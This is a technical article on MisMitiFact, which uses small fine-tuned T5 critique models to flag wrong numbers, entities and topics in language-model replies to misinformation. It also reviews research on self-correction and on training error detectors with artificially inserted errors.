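# Correcting wrong entities, numbers and topics in language-model text with small critique models trained on fact-checking articles

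## What the critique models do and why they are separate from the generator

A large language model can use a supplied document to write text such as a summary of a report, an answer to a question about a contract or a rebuttal of a false claim. Even with the document in its input, the model can name the wrong person, attach a figure to the wrong group or stray from the question. One remedy is to give the model criticism of its draft and have it revise, without changing the model itself. *Generating Grounded Responses to Counter Misinformation via Learning Efficient Fine-Grained Critiques* (Xu, Zhang and Deng, 2025) presents MisMitiFact, a system that does this for replies to misinformation. It uses three small language models, each of which checks the draft for one kind of error and writes a short correction.

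The *generator* is the large model that writes the draft and later revises it. A *critique model*, or critic, is a separate, smaller model that compares the draft with the *evidence* (the source text the draft must agree with) and writes a *critique*, a short statement of what is wrong. The *counter-response* is the short text that refutes a false statement, called the *claim*.

### The claim and the evidence

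The main example that Xu and colleagues use comes from Australian politics. Dr Ananda-Rajah, a politician, said of homelessness: "We have, tonight, 122,000 people sleeping rough." She added that eighty percent of them were women and that one in seven were 12 or younger. The evidence consists of official figures, with the children counted on census night:

| | All homeless people | People sleeping rough |
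|---|---|---|
| Number | 122,494 | 7,636 |
| Share who are male | 57 percent | 66 percent |
| Children under 12 | no figure | 208 (3 percent) |

The figure of 122,000 is about right for homelessness but some sixteen times too high for rough sleeping. The evidence contains two head counts and two male shares. The figures in each pair are easy to swap, and a sentence that uses the wrong one looks well sourced.

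### Hallucination relative to the evidence

People use "hallucination" both for false statements and for statements that a model had no basis for. In work on supplied evidence, it has the narrower meaning of a statement that the evidence contradicts or fails to support. Such a statement can still be true. For example, if a reply to Dr Ananda-Rajah correctly adds that Australia holds a census every five years, that is a hallucination because nothing in the evidence supports it. A reply can also be faithful to the evidence and wrong about the world. If the census missed half of the people sleeping rough, a reply that repeats the figure 7,636 is wrong about Australia, but a critic that sees only the evidence can't catch the mistake.

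Xu and colleagues use the word *element* for a piece of information that a reader can check by itself, and MisMitiFact has one critic for each of three kinds:

- A number error is a wrong figure, as in "7,636 Australians are homeless".
- An entity error is a wrong name of a person, place or organisation, as in a reply that credits the census figures to New Zealand.
- A topic error is a reply about something other than the claim. A paragraph on how officials run a census could be right in every sentence and leave the claim standing.

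They chose these three because claims worth fact-checking tend to concern prominent people, organisations, countries and events, so checking them means comparing names, numbers and subject matter. This reasoning is based on the errors in false claims. Applying it to a language model's drafts requires the further, plausible assumption that they contain the same kinds of error.

A counter-response has to meet two conditions. The condition of faithfulness runs as follows. Let *S* be the set of all statements in the response and *V* the set of those that the evidence can settle. The response is faithful if and only if the evidence entails every statement in *S*, and *S* − *V* = ∅, which means that no statement is left over that the evidence cannot settle. Refutation adds to this. Let *F* be the set of false statements in the claim. A response refutes the claim if it is faithful and also shows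 every member of *F* to be false. (The formula that Xu and colleagues print is weaker than this. It requires only that no false statement entail the response, and a response that copied an unrelated sentence from the evidence would pass. Their explanation in words is the one to go by.)

In the homelessness example, *F* has at least three members: the count, the share of women and the share of children. A reply that corrects only the count is faithful but does not refute the claim. The number and entity critics address faithfulness. The topic critic addresses refutation only loosely, since a reply can be on topic and still leave one of the three false statements uncorrected.

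### The loop

MisMitiFact produces a counter-response in four steps.

1. The generator receives the claim and the evidence and writes a draft.
2. The number critic, the entity critic and the topic critic each check the draft against the claim and the evidence, and each writes a critique. A critic that finds nothing wrong writes a sentence to that effect, such as "The entities are correct".
3. The system joins the three critiques into one text.
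4. The generator receives the claim and evidence again, together with the draft and the joined critiques, and writes a revised version.

No model's weights change during the loop. Xu and colleagues train the critics beforehand on fact-checkers' explanations, some intact and some with a deliberate error. The critics are fine-tuned copies of T5-large, a small, older language model, while the generators are Vicuna-1.5 and LLaMA-2, two open models from 2023. A number or entity critique gives both the wrong value and its replacement, so the small model does the harder task of finding the error and its correction, and the generator mostly rewrites the text.

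### Self-feedback

The generator could also critique its own output. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) introduced the version of this self-feedback that MisMitiFact competes with. It uses one model, three prompts and no training. The model writes a draft in response to the first prompt. The second prompt gives it the task and the draft to criticize, with worked examples of how to point to a phrase and propose a change. The third gives it the task and all earlier drafts and feedback, which it uses to try to write a better draft. The second and third prompts alternate until the feedback indicates that the draft is good enough, or for at most four rounds.

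Self-Refine brought large gains on open-ended tasks. Evaluators preferred GPT-4's dialogue replies with Self-Refine in 74.6 percent of cases and those without it in 25.4 percent. In mathematics GPT-4 barely improved, from 92.9 to 93.1 percent. Madaan and colleagues traced this to the feedback, because ChatGPT's comment was "everything looks good" for 94 percent of the maths problems. They also found that specific feedback helped more than generic feedback. When ChatGPT had to rewrite texts with the opposite sentiment, it scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none. This result gives some support to critiques that name one wrong value and its replacement, although the task did not test factual accuracy.

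One of two objections to self-feedback is that it takes extra computation. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, count one model call for a plain answer, three for an answer with one round of self-correction and five with two rounds. In MisMitiFact, the generator still writes both a draft and a revision, but three calls to much smaller models replace the feedback call in between. Xu and colleagues report about five times the throughput for that step, with final texts of comparable quality.

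The other complaint is that a model may miss its own errors for the same reasons it made them. The evidence on this is mixed, and most of it comes from mathematics and logic.

### Can a model find its own errors?

The standard evidence that language models are poor at correcting themselves comes from Huang and colleagues, who asked models to answer, review the answer and answer again, with no outside help. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5 percent to 91.5 after one round and 89.0 after two. Llama 2, from the family that supplies one of MisMitiFact's generators, fell from 62.0 to 36.5. On multiple-choice common-sense questions, GPT-3.5 dropped from 75.8 to 38.1 after one round, often because it replaced a right answer with a tempting wrong one. But when the experimenters used the answer key to stop the loop at a correct answer, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.9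 to 84.3 on GSM8K, so it could revise well enough but could not tell when revision was needed.

They also reran a Self-Refine task in which a model must write a sentence that includes a long list of given words. With a better initial prompt, the model scored 81.8 on its first attempt, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1. Part of the gain originally reported for self-correction had come from a weak initial prompt.

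In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed the field up to May 2024 and found no convincing case of a model correcting itself in general tasks using feedback it was prompted to produce. They concluded that the bottleneck is producing the feedback. Self-correction did work with reliable outside information, after fine-tuning on large amounts of feedback data, or where an answer splits into parts that are easy to check one at a time, such as a list of politicians born in New York. The survey also covers designs like MisMitiFact, in which a small fine-tuned model criticises a larger one, and treats the small model as a kind of external tool.

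Later work has complicated the picture. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated not knowing from not noticing. He placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own half-finished answer, and defined the blind spot as one minus the ratio of the success rates:

blind spot = 1 − (success when the error is the model's own) / (success when the error is the user's)

Llama-3.1-8B corrected 65.2 percent of the errors in GSM8K solutions when they came from the user, but only 1.9 percent when they were in its own answer. This relative drop of 97 percent is called the blind spot. Across 14 models without reasoning training, it averaged 64.5 percent on arithmetic and mathematics, and was similar on logic and object-tracking puzzles. It was small or absent in reasoning models, which learn from long worked solutions with many self-corrections. *The Self-Correction Illusion*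 (2026) likewise attributes the failure in maths and logic to the conversational role under which the text appears.

This evidence for separate critics is weaker than it looks. Self-Refine already gives the draft to the model in a new prompt, which is closer to Tsui's easy condition than to his hard one. If the only problem is how the text is labelled, a new prompt would fix it with far less work than a new model.

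Some recent results favour having a model criticise its own output. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models and found that reviewing their own answers removed on average 65.66 percent of the errors on SAT problems, logical puzzles where a proposed solution is easy to check. The review made a right answer wrong in at most 2.1 percent of cases on these puzzles, but in up to 13.25 percent on harder reasoning and knowledge questions, where gains were also smaller and uneven. In mathematics, *Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) compared a longer procedure with and without its explicit critique step. The step added between 0 and 6.7 points overall, and on MATH500, a set of 500 problems, it added 1.2 points for one model and 2.4 for another. On planning tasks the reports conflict. *Enhancing LLM Planning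 Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) reports gains with no external checker, but *Governance Records as Supervision* (2026) cites work by Stechly and colleagues in which self-critique could make plans worse and the improvement came from a sound external checker.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to facts in a document. In their survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue that self-criticism cannot fill gaps in what a model knows. Tsui's small test on factual errors is consistent with that. Two models corrected only 5.3 and 10.8 percent of their own factual errors when he presented the errors as a user's. But the generator in MisMitiFact is given the evidence, so it can find the number of Australians who sleep rough in the text instead of having to recall it.

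The closest experiment is by Wadhwa, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Refine with Fine-Grained Natural Language Feedback*, who revised summaries to make them agree with a source document. In one arrangement a model commented on every sentence, deciding for itself which were wrong, and then revised the summary. In another, a separate small fact-checker called MiniCheck picked out the unsupported sentences first, and the critic explained only those. The gains on one of their consistency scores, for summaries from a dataset called MediaSum, were as follows:

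| Model that criticises and revises | Without separate detector | With separate detector |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned | −0.01 | 0.09 |

GPT-4 gained only 0.03 when it revised without writing any feedback, so explicit criticism helped this strong model, while a separate detector did not improve the score. This is not a clean test of whether a model misses its own errors, because Llama 2 wrote all the drafts in one of the two test sets and GPT-4 was criticising another model's work there. Still, the result suggests that a strong generator can check a text against a source when asked. For this kind of error, the case for separate critics then rests more on cost than on what the generator cannot do, and it was probably stronger for Vicuna-1.5 and LLaMA-2 than it is for newer models.

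The results for the smaller models are less encouraging for MisMitiFact. Wadhwa and colleagues had trained those critics to write either "no error" or an explanation of the error, but the critics achieved almost nothing until another model took over the detection. MisMitiFact's critics are even smaller and also have to both detect and explain errors. Their advantage is a narrow task, since each critic handles one kind of element and uses fixed wording.

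A generator could also answer narrow questions about its own draft, one each on numbers, entities and topic, without a separate critique model. The survey by Kamoi and colleagues gives some reason to expect this to work, since such checks split an answer into easy parts. None of the five baselines in Xu and colleagues' study does this. Their comparison with Self-Refine therefore changes both the model that criticises and the questions it answers, so it cannot separate their effects.

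## Making training examples from fact-checking articles

Each training example pairs a claim, its evidence and a text to check with the critique that the model should write. Earlier critique models learned from critiques that people had written. To avoid that expense, Xu and colleagues start with correct text and insert an error themselves. Because they know what they changed, they know what the critique should be.

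A fact-checking article usually has four parts: the claim, the evidence a fact-checker gathered from credible sources, a verdict such as "true", "false" or "mixed", and an *explanation*, a short passage that gives the reasons for the verdict. The explanation is close to what the generator should write, since it refutes the same claim from the same evidence. A training example can therefore use the explanation as the correct draft and a damaged copy of it as the faulty one. This assumes that the names and numbers in the explanation agree with the evidence, which Xu and colleagues take for granted, but there is reason to doubt it for one of their two datasets.

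### From an explanation to a training example

The procedure runs as follows.

1. Keep the articles about false claims.
2. Find the numbers and named entities in the explanation and in the evidence, using spaCy, an open-source library for language processing.
3. Replace one number in the explanation with a different number from the same evidence. Do the same, separately, with named entities.
4. Write the critique by filling in a template. For numbers it is "*x* is not correct, the correct number is *y*", where *x* is the inserted value and *y* the original. For entities the second half reads "the correct text is *y*".
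5. Repeat with other values, up to 20 times per claim.
6. Add the unaltered explanation, with the critique "The numbers are correct" or "The entities are correct".
7. For the topic critic, have Google's Gemini model write three off-topic explanations per claim, and pair the unaltered explanation with a sentence saying that it is on topic.

In the homelessness example, a journalist might explain that "only 7,636 people were sleeping rough". Replacing that number with the count of all homeless people gives "only 122,494 people were sleeping rough", and the template produces the critique "122,494 is not correct, the correct number is 7,636". The altered explanation and its critique form a *counterfactual instance*. The number critic trains on this instance together with the claim and the evidence, and also on the original explanation with the critique "The numbers are correct".

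The cap could mean 20 altered explanations each for numbers and entities, or 20 shared between the two. The calculations below assume 20 each.

### Which swaps are hard

If Xu and colleagues had inserted a random number instead, such as 48,213, a critic could catch the error just by checking whether that number occurs in the evidence. But 122,494 does occur there, in the same sentence as the correct figure, so the critic has to work out which group of people each figure counts. Generators make this kind of mistake too. In Xu and colleagues' demonstration, the draft reply said that 66 percent of all homeless people were men, but that is the figure for people sleeping rough.

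But many values in the same evidence make errors that are easy to spot. Replacing 7,636 with 208 makes a hard error because 208 counts children who were sleeping rough, while replacing it with 12 makes an easy one because 12 is an age in the evidence. Years are even worse replacements, because a critic could learn to object to any year before "people" without comparing the sentence with the evidence. For example, if the evidence mentioned the year of the census, the procedure could produce "only 2021 people were sleeping rough".

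How often this happens depends on the rule for what may replace what. The swapping method comes from research on automatic summaries of news articles. In *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a model, FactCC, to tell whether a summary sentence agrees with its article. They noticed that summarisers most often got names, numbers and pronouns wrong, so they introduced errors of those kinds into sentences from news articles, again using spaCy. Their rule let names of people, places and institutions replace one another. Dates and all other numeric values could also replace one another, so a year could replace a headcount. One of their examples turns "Charlton coach Guy Luzon" into "Charlton coach Bordeaux", an error readers can spot without seeing the article.

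*Factual Error Correction for Abstractive Summarization Models* (Cao, Dong and colleagues, 2020) later restricted swaps to items of the same type, with dates kept separate from other numbers. In one training example, the number of passengers and crew members who fell ill on a cruise ship is changed from 100 to 95, which is the number of passengers who had symptoms. *GO FIGURE* (2020) and *CLIFF* (2021), two other studies of errors in summaries, also replace an entity only with another of the same type.

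Xu and colleagues returned to something like the looser rule. They describe one group for numbers and one for named entities, and don't mention matching by type within either. Public health articles are full of dates, ages, doses and percentages, so many of their number swaps are probably easy to spot. Restricting swaps to values with the same label would take almost no extra work, since the software that finds the entities also labels them.

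One drawback of taking every replacement from the evidence is that the training examples never include invented values. No swap could credit the Australian census to New Zealand, for example, because New Zealand does not appear in the evidence. *GO FIGURE* covers such cases by also drawing replacements from all the other documents in its collection. A critic trained only on swaps within the evidence isn't taught to catch invented names, but it may still do so, since they should be easier to spot than misplaced ones.

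Some of the critiques will also be wrong. If the evidence uses both "CDC" and "Centers for Disease Control and Prevention", a program that compares strings treats them as different entities, swaps one for the other and attaches a critique that marks a true sentence as wrong. Numbers that the journalist calculated cause a different problem. If the explanation describes a claim as 16 times too high, the swap replaces 16 with a figure from the evidence, and the critique gives 16 as the correct number even though it isn't in the evidence. This trains the critic to make up corrections, when it is supposed to correct made-up content from the generator. Xu and colleagues don't report how often either problem occurs.

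### The two datasets

PUBHEALTH contains 11,800 fact-checked claims about public health. Journalists gathered the evidence and wrote the explanations, and each claim is labelled "true", "false", "unproven" or "mixture". Xu and colleagues use the 2,153 claims labelled "false" or "mixture", so their training data include some claims that are partly true.

The other dataset pairs false statements about COVID-19 vaccines from Twitter with replies by crowdworkers, which take the place of the journalists' explanations. Xu and colleagues retrieved 307 of these statements. The dataset came without evidence, so they used one web page, "Facts about COVID-19 Vaccines" from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, as the evidence for every statement.

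| | PUBHEALTH | COVID-19 vaccines |
|---|---|---|
| Claims used | 2,153 | 307 |
| Evidence | separate text for each claim | one web page for all claims |
| Average length of evidence, in tokens | 1,147 | 1,547 |
| Numbers in the evidence | 23.49 | 10 |
| Numbers per explanation | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| Named entities in the evidence | 36.04 | 9 |
| Named entities per explanation | 1.19 | 0.60 |

The assumption about correct explanations is weakest here. Xu and colleagues matched the page to the replies after crowdworkers had written them, so a reply may well name a study or an official that the page does not mention. Such a reply is unfaithful to the evidence even if it is true, but the entity critic still trains on it with the label "The entities are correct".

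### How many examples, and how many of them are wrong

The table shows an average of 0.62 numbers per PUBHEALTH explanation, so at most 62 percent of explanations contain a number. At least 38 percent have no number to swap when making training examples for the number critic. The true share without numbers is higher, because some explanations contain several.

Xu and colleagues train on 80 percent of the claims, or about 1,720 from PUBHEALTH. If the average holds for that portion, at most about 1,070 explanations can yield a wrong number. Each of those has around 23 numbers in its evidence, so many should reach the cap of 20 altered copies, which gives an upper limit of about 21,000 altered examples. But the copies of one explanation share the same claim and evidence, and the same correct answer if the explanation has only one number, so the number critic has at most about a thousand different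 situations to learn from.

The problem is much worse in the vaccine dataset. Eighty percent of its 307 claims is 246, and at 0.07 numbers per explanation, these contain about 17 numbers in total. The web page has ten replacement numbers, so the procedure can make about 170 altered examples, all from the same page and from no more than 17 replies. If Xu and colleagues trained a separate number critic on this dataset, it had very little to learn from. If they pooled the datasets, almost everything the critic learned about numbers came from PUBHEALTH. Entities are more plentiful, with about 150 in the training replies and up to nine replacements for each.

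The caps also affect the proportion of correct texts in a critic's training data. Each explanation that reaches the cap produces 20 wrong versions and one correct one. The number critic for PUBHEALTH has at most 21,000 altered examples and about 1,720 intact ones, a ratio of up to 12 to 1. If only three in ten explanations contain a number, the ratio is still 6 to 1. The ratio could reach 20 to 1 for the entity critic and is 3 to 1 for the topic critic. Xu and colleagues don't describe any step to correct this imbalance.

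Cao and colleagues altered 30 percent of their training summaries to match an estimate of how often real summaries contain errors. *Factual Error Correction for Abstractive Summaries Using Entity Retrieval* (2022) altered 50 percent, on the grounds that many real summaries are correct.

A critic trained almost entirely on examples with errors may learn to report errors by default. The number data make this worse, because the examples without a number are all labelled correct and nearly all those with one are labelled wrong. A model could get most of them right by labelling any text that contains a number wrong. The drafts it later has to check are full of numbers (the one in the demonstration has four), so a critic that had learned this shortcut would raise many false alarms. Whether the real critics learned it would have to be measured, but the risk is plausible. The model that Cao and colleagues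 trained, with 70 percent of its examples intact, still changed 26 percent of the correct summaries in their artificial test set. Lowering the cap or repeating the intact examples would be an easy precaution.

### Off-topic explanations

Swapping a single word can't make an explanation off-topic, so Xu and colleagues use a language model, Gemini, to write off-topic explanations. They give Gemini the claim, the explanation and the evidence, and ask it to rewrite the explanation so that it no longer addresses the claim but still concerns the evidence. In the homelessness example, the result could be a paragraph about how many children the census counted. Gemini also fills in a template sentence that names the subject of the claim and the subject of the rewritten explanation, and this sentence becomes the critique.

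Keeping the rewritten text close to the evidence makes sense for the same reason as swapping within the evidence. An obviously unrelated paragraph, such as one about football, would teach the critic little. However, Gemini wrote every off-topic example and people wrote every on-topic one, so a critic can score well in training by recognising the style of a language model. That style won't help it identify off-topic text in use, when a language model writes all the drafts.

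The length of a text is a smaller clue to whether it is off-topic. The prompt asks for a text about as long as the claim, but asking for one about as long as the explanation would have been better. Claims average 24 tokens and explanations 32 in PUBHEALTH, compared with 53 and 37 in the vaccine dataset. If Gemini followed the instruction, length alone separates many off-topic texts from on-topic ones.

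Kryściński and colleagues addressed the problem of style by translating some of their sentences into another language and back, and using the results as further correct examples. A change of wording was then no longer a sign of an error. Xu and colleagues could have had Gemini paraphrase the intact explanations, so that both kinds of example would be in Gemini's wording.

### Artificial errors and natural ones

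Summarisation researchers have studied more closely than Xu and colleagues whether a model trained on planted errors can find real ones. The first results were encouraging. Kryściński and colleagues tested FactCC on 503 sentences produced by real summarisers, and it reached 74 percent accuracy on a measure where guessing scores 50. The same base model scored about 52 percent after training on either of two large datasets that people had labelled for related tasks, one of them fact-checking. Training on artificial errors of roughly the right kind therefore worked better than training on human labels made for related tasks.

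Correction was harder. Cao and colleagues trained a model to rewrite a damaged summary into the original, using the article. On their artificial test set, it restored 62 percent of 5,780 damaged summaries exactly. On the summaries that Kryściński and colleagues had collected, 62 of which contained real errors, it corrected 11, or 18 percent. The true gap is probably larger, because the artificial test required an exact match with the original, while the real one only required a human reader to judge the result consistent.

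An article reported that an attack had killed 147 people, including 142 students, and that 19 of the injured were in critical condition. The summariser merged these two facts and wrote that 147 people, including 142 students, were in critical condition. The corrector changed 147 to 19 but left "including 142 students" unchanged. Replacing a single value cannot repair this kind of error. MisMitiFact's number critic has the same limitation because it trains on examples with one wrong value and one right one.

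Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, compared the two sorts of error directly, classifying the real errors in news summaries from two collections. In XSum, where each summary condenses a BBC article into one sentence, 60 percent of the errors added information that was not in the article. In CNN/Daily Mail, where summaries stay closer to the article's wording, only 14 percent of the summaries had an error, and most of those errors came from compressing or joining sentences. One such summary said two boys were in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands" when they were in hospital after a trip there. Swapped names and numbers do not closely resemble the errors in either collection.

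They then trained detectors on artificial errors. Some of these came from the swaps of Kryściński and colleagues, and the rest from a paraphrasing model, whose tenth-best output they assumed to contain mistakes. The detectors scored over 90 percent on artificial errors not seen in training. On real CNN/Daily Mail errors, most scored around 75 percent and the best scored 76.7. On XSum they scored between 51 and 54 percent, hardly better than guessing.

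Goyal and Durrett trained a detector on 2,000 real XSum summaries in which people had marked the wrong words, and it reached 78.7 percent on XSum. On CNN/Daily Mail, however, no detector trained on human-labelled data scored above 55.9 percent, far below the detectors trained on swaps. So how closely the training errors resemble the errors in use matters more than whether a person or a program supplied them.

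It is hard to say how closely the swapped errors in MisMitiFact resemble those its generators make. The generators receive the evidence and have to write a short reply, which should bring them nearer to the CNN/Daily Mail case, where swaps worked tolerably. *CLIFF* offers some support, since it found that over 55 percent of the errors that misuse information from the article involve named entities. But the critics are trained on journalists' sentences, which contain 0.62 numbers on average, and then applied to drafts that are longer, contain more numbers and often repeat the claim's false figure to deny it. A draft that says "The claim that 122,000 people are sleeping rough is inaccurate" contains a wrong number that the critic must leave alone. Someone could settle much of this in a few days by collecting a few hundred drafts from Vicuna and LLaMA-2 and counting the errors by kind, which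 Xu and colleagues do not report doing.

### Errors written by language models

The obvious alternative to swapping words is to have a language model write the errors. *CLIFF* already did this in part, by blanking out a name and generating new text in its place, and PURR, a model that edits text directly, also learns from corruptions that a language model wrote. Bai, Si and colleagues (2026), in *InFi-Check*, carry the idea furthest. Their pipeline has five stages:

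1. A language model reads a news or encyclopedia article and writes a summary of it.
2. Another model finds the sentences in the article that support each sentence of the summary. Three models vote on whether the support is sufficient, and a model rewrites any sentence that fails until it passes.
3. A model receives a sentence with its supporting evidence and an instruction to introduce one specific kind of error. It analyses the sentence, plans the change and writes down why the result is wrong.
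4. The model writes the faulty sentence.
5. The pipeline assembles a training example from the faulty sentence, the evidence, the type of error, the reason and the correction.

The pipeline introduces six types of error in nine ways, including swapping entities, stating a forecast as a fact, reversing cause and effect, and merging two sentences so that one person gets the actions of both. Bai and colleagues made 15,660 training examples from 1,263 documents and used them to fine-tune two models of about 8 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the Llama-based model named the right type of error. The two middle columns give results on the pipeline's own test set, and the last column gives results on FRANK, a collection of real errors that people have annotated.

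| Type of error | Training examples | InFi-Checker | GPT-4o, with one example in the prompt | InFi-Checker on FRANK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong action or relation | 2,946 | 95.3 | 84.7 | 28.1 |
| Wrong entity | 1,998 | 90.5 | 61.9 | 62.1 |
| Wrong time, place or other circumstance | 1,386 | 79.3 | 44.8 | 34.5 |
| Wrong reference, as with a pronoun | 2,889 | 95.3 | 75.0 | 21.0 |
| Wrong link between events | 1,495 | 86.7 | 0.0 | 14.5 |
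| Information not in the document | 1,457 | 100.0 | 94.7 | 9.5 |
| No error | 3,489 | 89.3 | 91.7 | 79.0 |

On its own test set, the small model, InFi-Checker, beats GPT-4o on every type of error. That set favours InFi-Checker because the same pipeline wrote both the training and the test errors. Some of the categories are also small, with only 21 entity errors. Scores are much lower on the real errors in FRANK. Bai and colleagues point out that this test understates what the models can do, because many of the summaries contain several errors and a model tends to name only one. This also affects GPT-4o, which averages 31.8 percent across the seven categories, against 35.5 for InFi-Checker. The training therefore still helps on real errors, but the lead over GPT-4o is about 4 points instead of 26.

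Another test by Bai and colleagues suggests that even the choice of model used to write the errors matters. They built a second test set with the same nine methods but used DeepSeek-V3.2 to write the errors. The Llama-based model's average fell from 90.9 to 80.7 percent, still far above the other models they tried, but its accuracy on entity errors fell from 90.5 to 38.1 percent. It is a little worrying that this accuracy depends so much on which model wrote the errors, because entity errors are the type closest to what MisMitiFact's entity critic looks for.

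Bai and colleagues retrained their other model, based on Qwen, on the same texts with only two labels, "hallucinated" and "no error". When they scored all models on that simpler question, the retrained version reached 72.0 percent on FRANK, compared with 72.3 percent for the original Qwen model, so what it learned from the artificial errors did not carry over to real ones. The version trained to name the error type, cite the evidence and write the correction reached 80.8 percent. MisMitiFact's templates also make the critic identify the wrong value and give its replacement, and these results suggest that this is a better use of artificial errors than training on a verdict alone.

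### The supply of fact-checks

InFi-Check needs only documents, which are plentiful. MisMitiFact needs fact-checks, and its first step discards most of them, keeping only 2,153 claims from PUBHEALTH, or 18 percent of the collection. The number and entity critics could probably be trained without that filter, because explanations of why a claim is true also contain names and numbers that agree with the evidence, and these can be swapped for wrong ones just as well. Only the topic critic has a clear reason to train on replies to false claims, and that reason is not very strong.

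When collecting new fact-checks, a developer can often get the claim and the verdict from ClaimReview, a machine-readable markup that many publishers add to their pages. A critic also needs the evidence and the explanation, which the developer must extract from the article itself, under the publisher's terms. In the vaccine dataset, the evidence was missing and a substitute had to be found.

When the source documents have no fact-checks, a language model has to write the correct text as well as the errors, and it can get the correct text wrong. Annotators examined 100 of InFi-Check's training examples and found a flaw in 22. In 11 of these the supposedly correct summary was wrong, in 6 the cited evidence was incomplete, and in the other 5 the errors were poorly labelled or explained.

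## Training the critique models and choosing what they output

Each critic starts as a copy of T5-large, a model with 738 million parameters that Google researchers released in 2019. T5 is a *text-to-text* model, which means it handles every task by taking in one string and producing another. To classify a film review, it might output the word "positive". Its encoder turns the whole input into vectors. Its decoder then uses those vectors to produce the output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, taking into account the tokens it has already produced. Google's researchers first trained T5 on general text, mostly by having it fill in missing stretches. Fine-tuning continues the training on examples of a single task, here inputs paired with their critiques.

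### One input and target for each critic

With the short claim "122,000 people sleeping rough" and the Australian figures as evidence, the three critics could train on these examples:

| Critic | Text to check | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Only 122,494 people were sleeping rough. | 122,494 is not correct, the correct number is 7,636 |
| Entity | 208 children were sleeping rough in Melbourne. | Melbourne is not correct, the correct text is Australia |
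| Topic | Most homeless people are male. | The claim is about how many people sleep rough, but the explanation is not correct because it is about the share of homeless people who are male. |

The number example comes from Xu and colleagues. The other two are illustrations. The entity example assumes that the evidence also mentions Melbourne, though the real evidence names only Australia.

Training adjusts the model's parameters θ to make the target *y* more probable given the input *x*. The quantity to minimise is

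L(θ) = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x; θ)

where yₜ is the *t*-th token of the target. Most of a number critique is the same in every example, so the model soon learns the fixed words, and the remaining loss comes from the few places where the targets differ. At the first token the model has to choose between "The", which opens "The numbers are correct", and a digit. It then has to copy the wrong value from the text and find the right one in the evidence. The critic therefore decides whether there is an error before it has written anything at all, which matters for the choice of output format below.

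Xu and colleagues trained for five epochs (passes through the data) with a learning rate of 1e-5. Training all three critics took about 30 hours in total on machines that each had one NVIDIA RTX 3090, a gaming graphics card. A university group or a small newsroom could afford that. Two newer recipes for models of about this size use higher learning rates, 1e-4 and 2e-4, so higher values are worth trying when repeating the work.

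Two other settings are unclear. Xu and colleagues report an output length of 5 to 30 tokens, but also a maximum of 150 for generated critiques. The topic critique in the table is about 30 tokens long, so a 30-token limit would cut many topic critiques short. They also report a temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token, of 1.0. If the critics sample at that setting, a critic that gives the right number a probability of 70 percent will write it only 70 percent of the time. Always taking the most probable token is safer when there is one right answer.

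### One critic for each element or one for all

Three critics have about 2.2 billion parameters in total, and each has to process the same evidence. A single T5 could do all three jobs. Google's researchers trained the original T5 on many tasks at once, marking each task with a short prefix in the input, and a developer could likewise put "check the numbers" or "check the entities" before the claim. This would cut the memory needed by two thirds without changing the training data, although each draft would still need three passes.

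Xu and colleagues test the system with the topic critic removed, and again with the number and entity critics both removed. These tests measure only whether the critiques help. Showing that the critiques have to come from separate models would require a comparison with a joint critic, which the paper doesn't include.

The usual argument for separate models is that a small model has limited capacity. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Check Grounded Claim Factuality with Human Test-Taking Strategies*, give this reason for training two copies of Qwen3-0.6B, which is slightly smaller than T5-large. But they divide the work differently: one copy breaks a claim into *atomic facts*, statements a reader can check one at a time, and the other checks each fact against the document.

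They compared this two-step method with a single prompt that does both steps, using larger Qwen3 models without extra training. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects, so guessing scores 50. For the model with 30 billion parameters, separating the steps raised the score from 72.3 to 78.0 on FacTax-Benchmark, a set of news and dialogue summaries. On LLM-AggreFact, a larger collection of claims paired with documents and human verdicts, the score rose from 74.4 to 76.3.

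Splitting a draft into statements would also help the number critic, which learns to report only one wrong value at a time. If two of the four numbers in Xu and colleagues' demonstration draft were wrong, the critic would have to report both, which it was not trained to do. A single statement rarely contains more than two numbers. Splitting requires more calls to the critic, and it has to preserve context, since "66 percent were men" is useless unless the statement also names the group.

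### A template or free text

A critique in a fixed template takes no effort to write and is easy for a program to check. Given "66 is not correct, the correct number is 57", a few lines of code can confirm that 66 occurs in the draft and 57 in the evidence, and discard the critique otherwise. Xu and colleagues don't describe such a check. It would catch most of the replacements that a critic makes up, but it would also reject some valid ones, such as a number that the evidence spells out in words.

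But the template leaves out a lot. In the homelessness draft, changing 66 to 57 corrects the statement about men, but so does keeping 66 and changing the group to people sleeping rough. If the draft used 66 twice, once correctly, the critique would not show which one was wrong. The template also has no way to indicate that the evidence contains no relevant figure. Every training critique that reports a wrong number supplies a replacement, so the critic has to either accept an invented number or replace it with another.

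Free text can handle that case. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Model Factuality with Fine-grained Critique-based Evaluator*, trained a checker called FenCE that writes a critique of each claim and then labels it "supported", "contradictory" or "unverified". One claim in their data is that conservationists want a national project to protect forests in Wales. The critique says that the article doesn't mention this, and the label is "unverified". For a claim that the actor Chadwick Boseman was born in 1977, the critique says that all the documents give 1976.

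They made the training data as follows:

1. Collect public datasets in which people have judged whether statements written by models agree with a document.
2. Have Llama3-70B-chat, a large open model, write ten candidate critiques for each statement, each followed by a label.
3. Keep a critique whose label agrees with the human judgement. If none agrees, discard the example.
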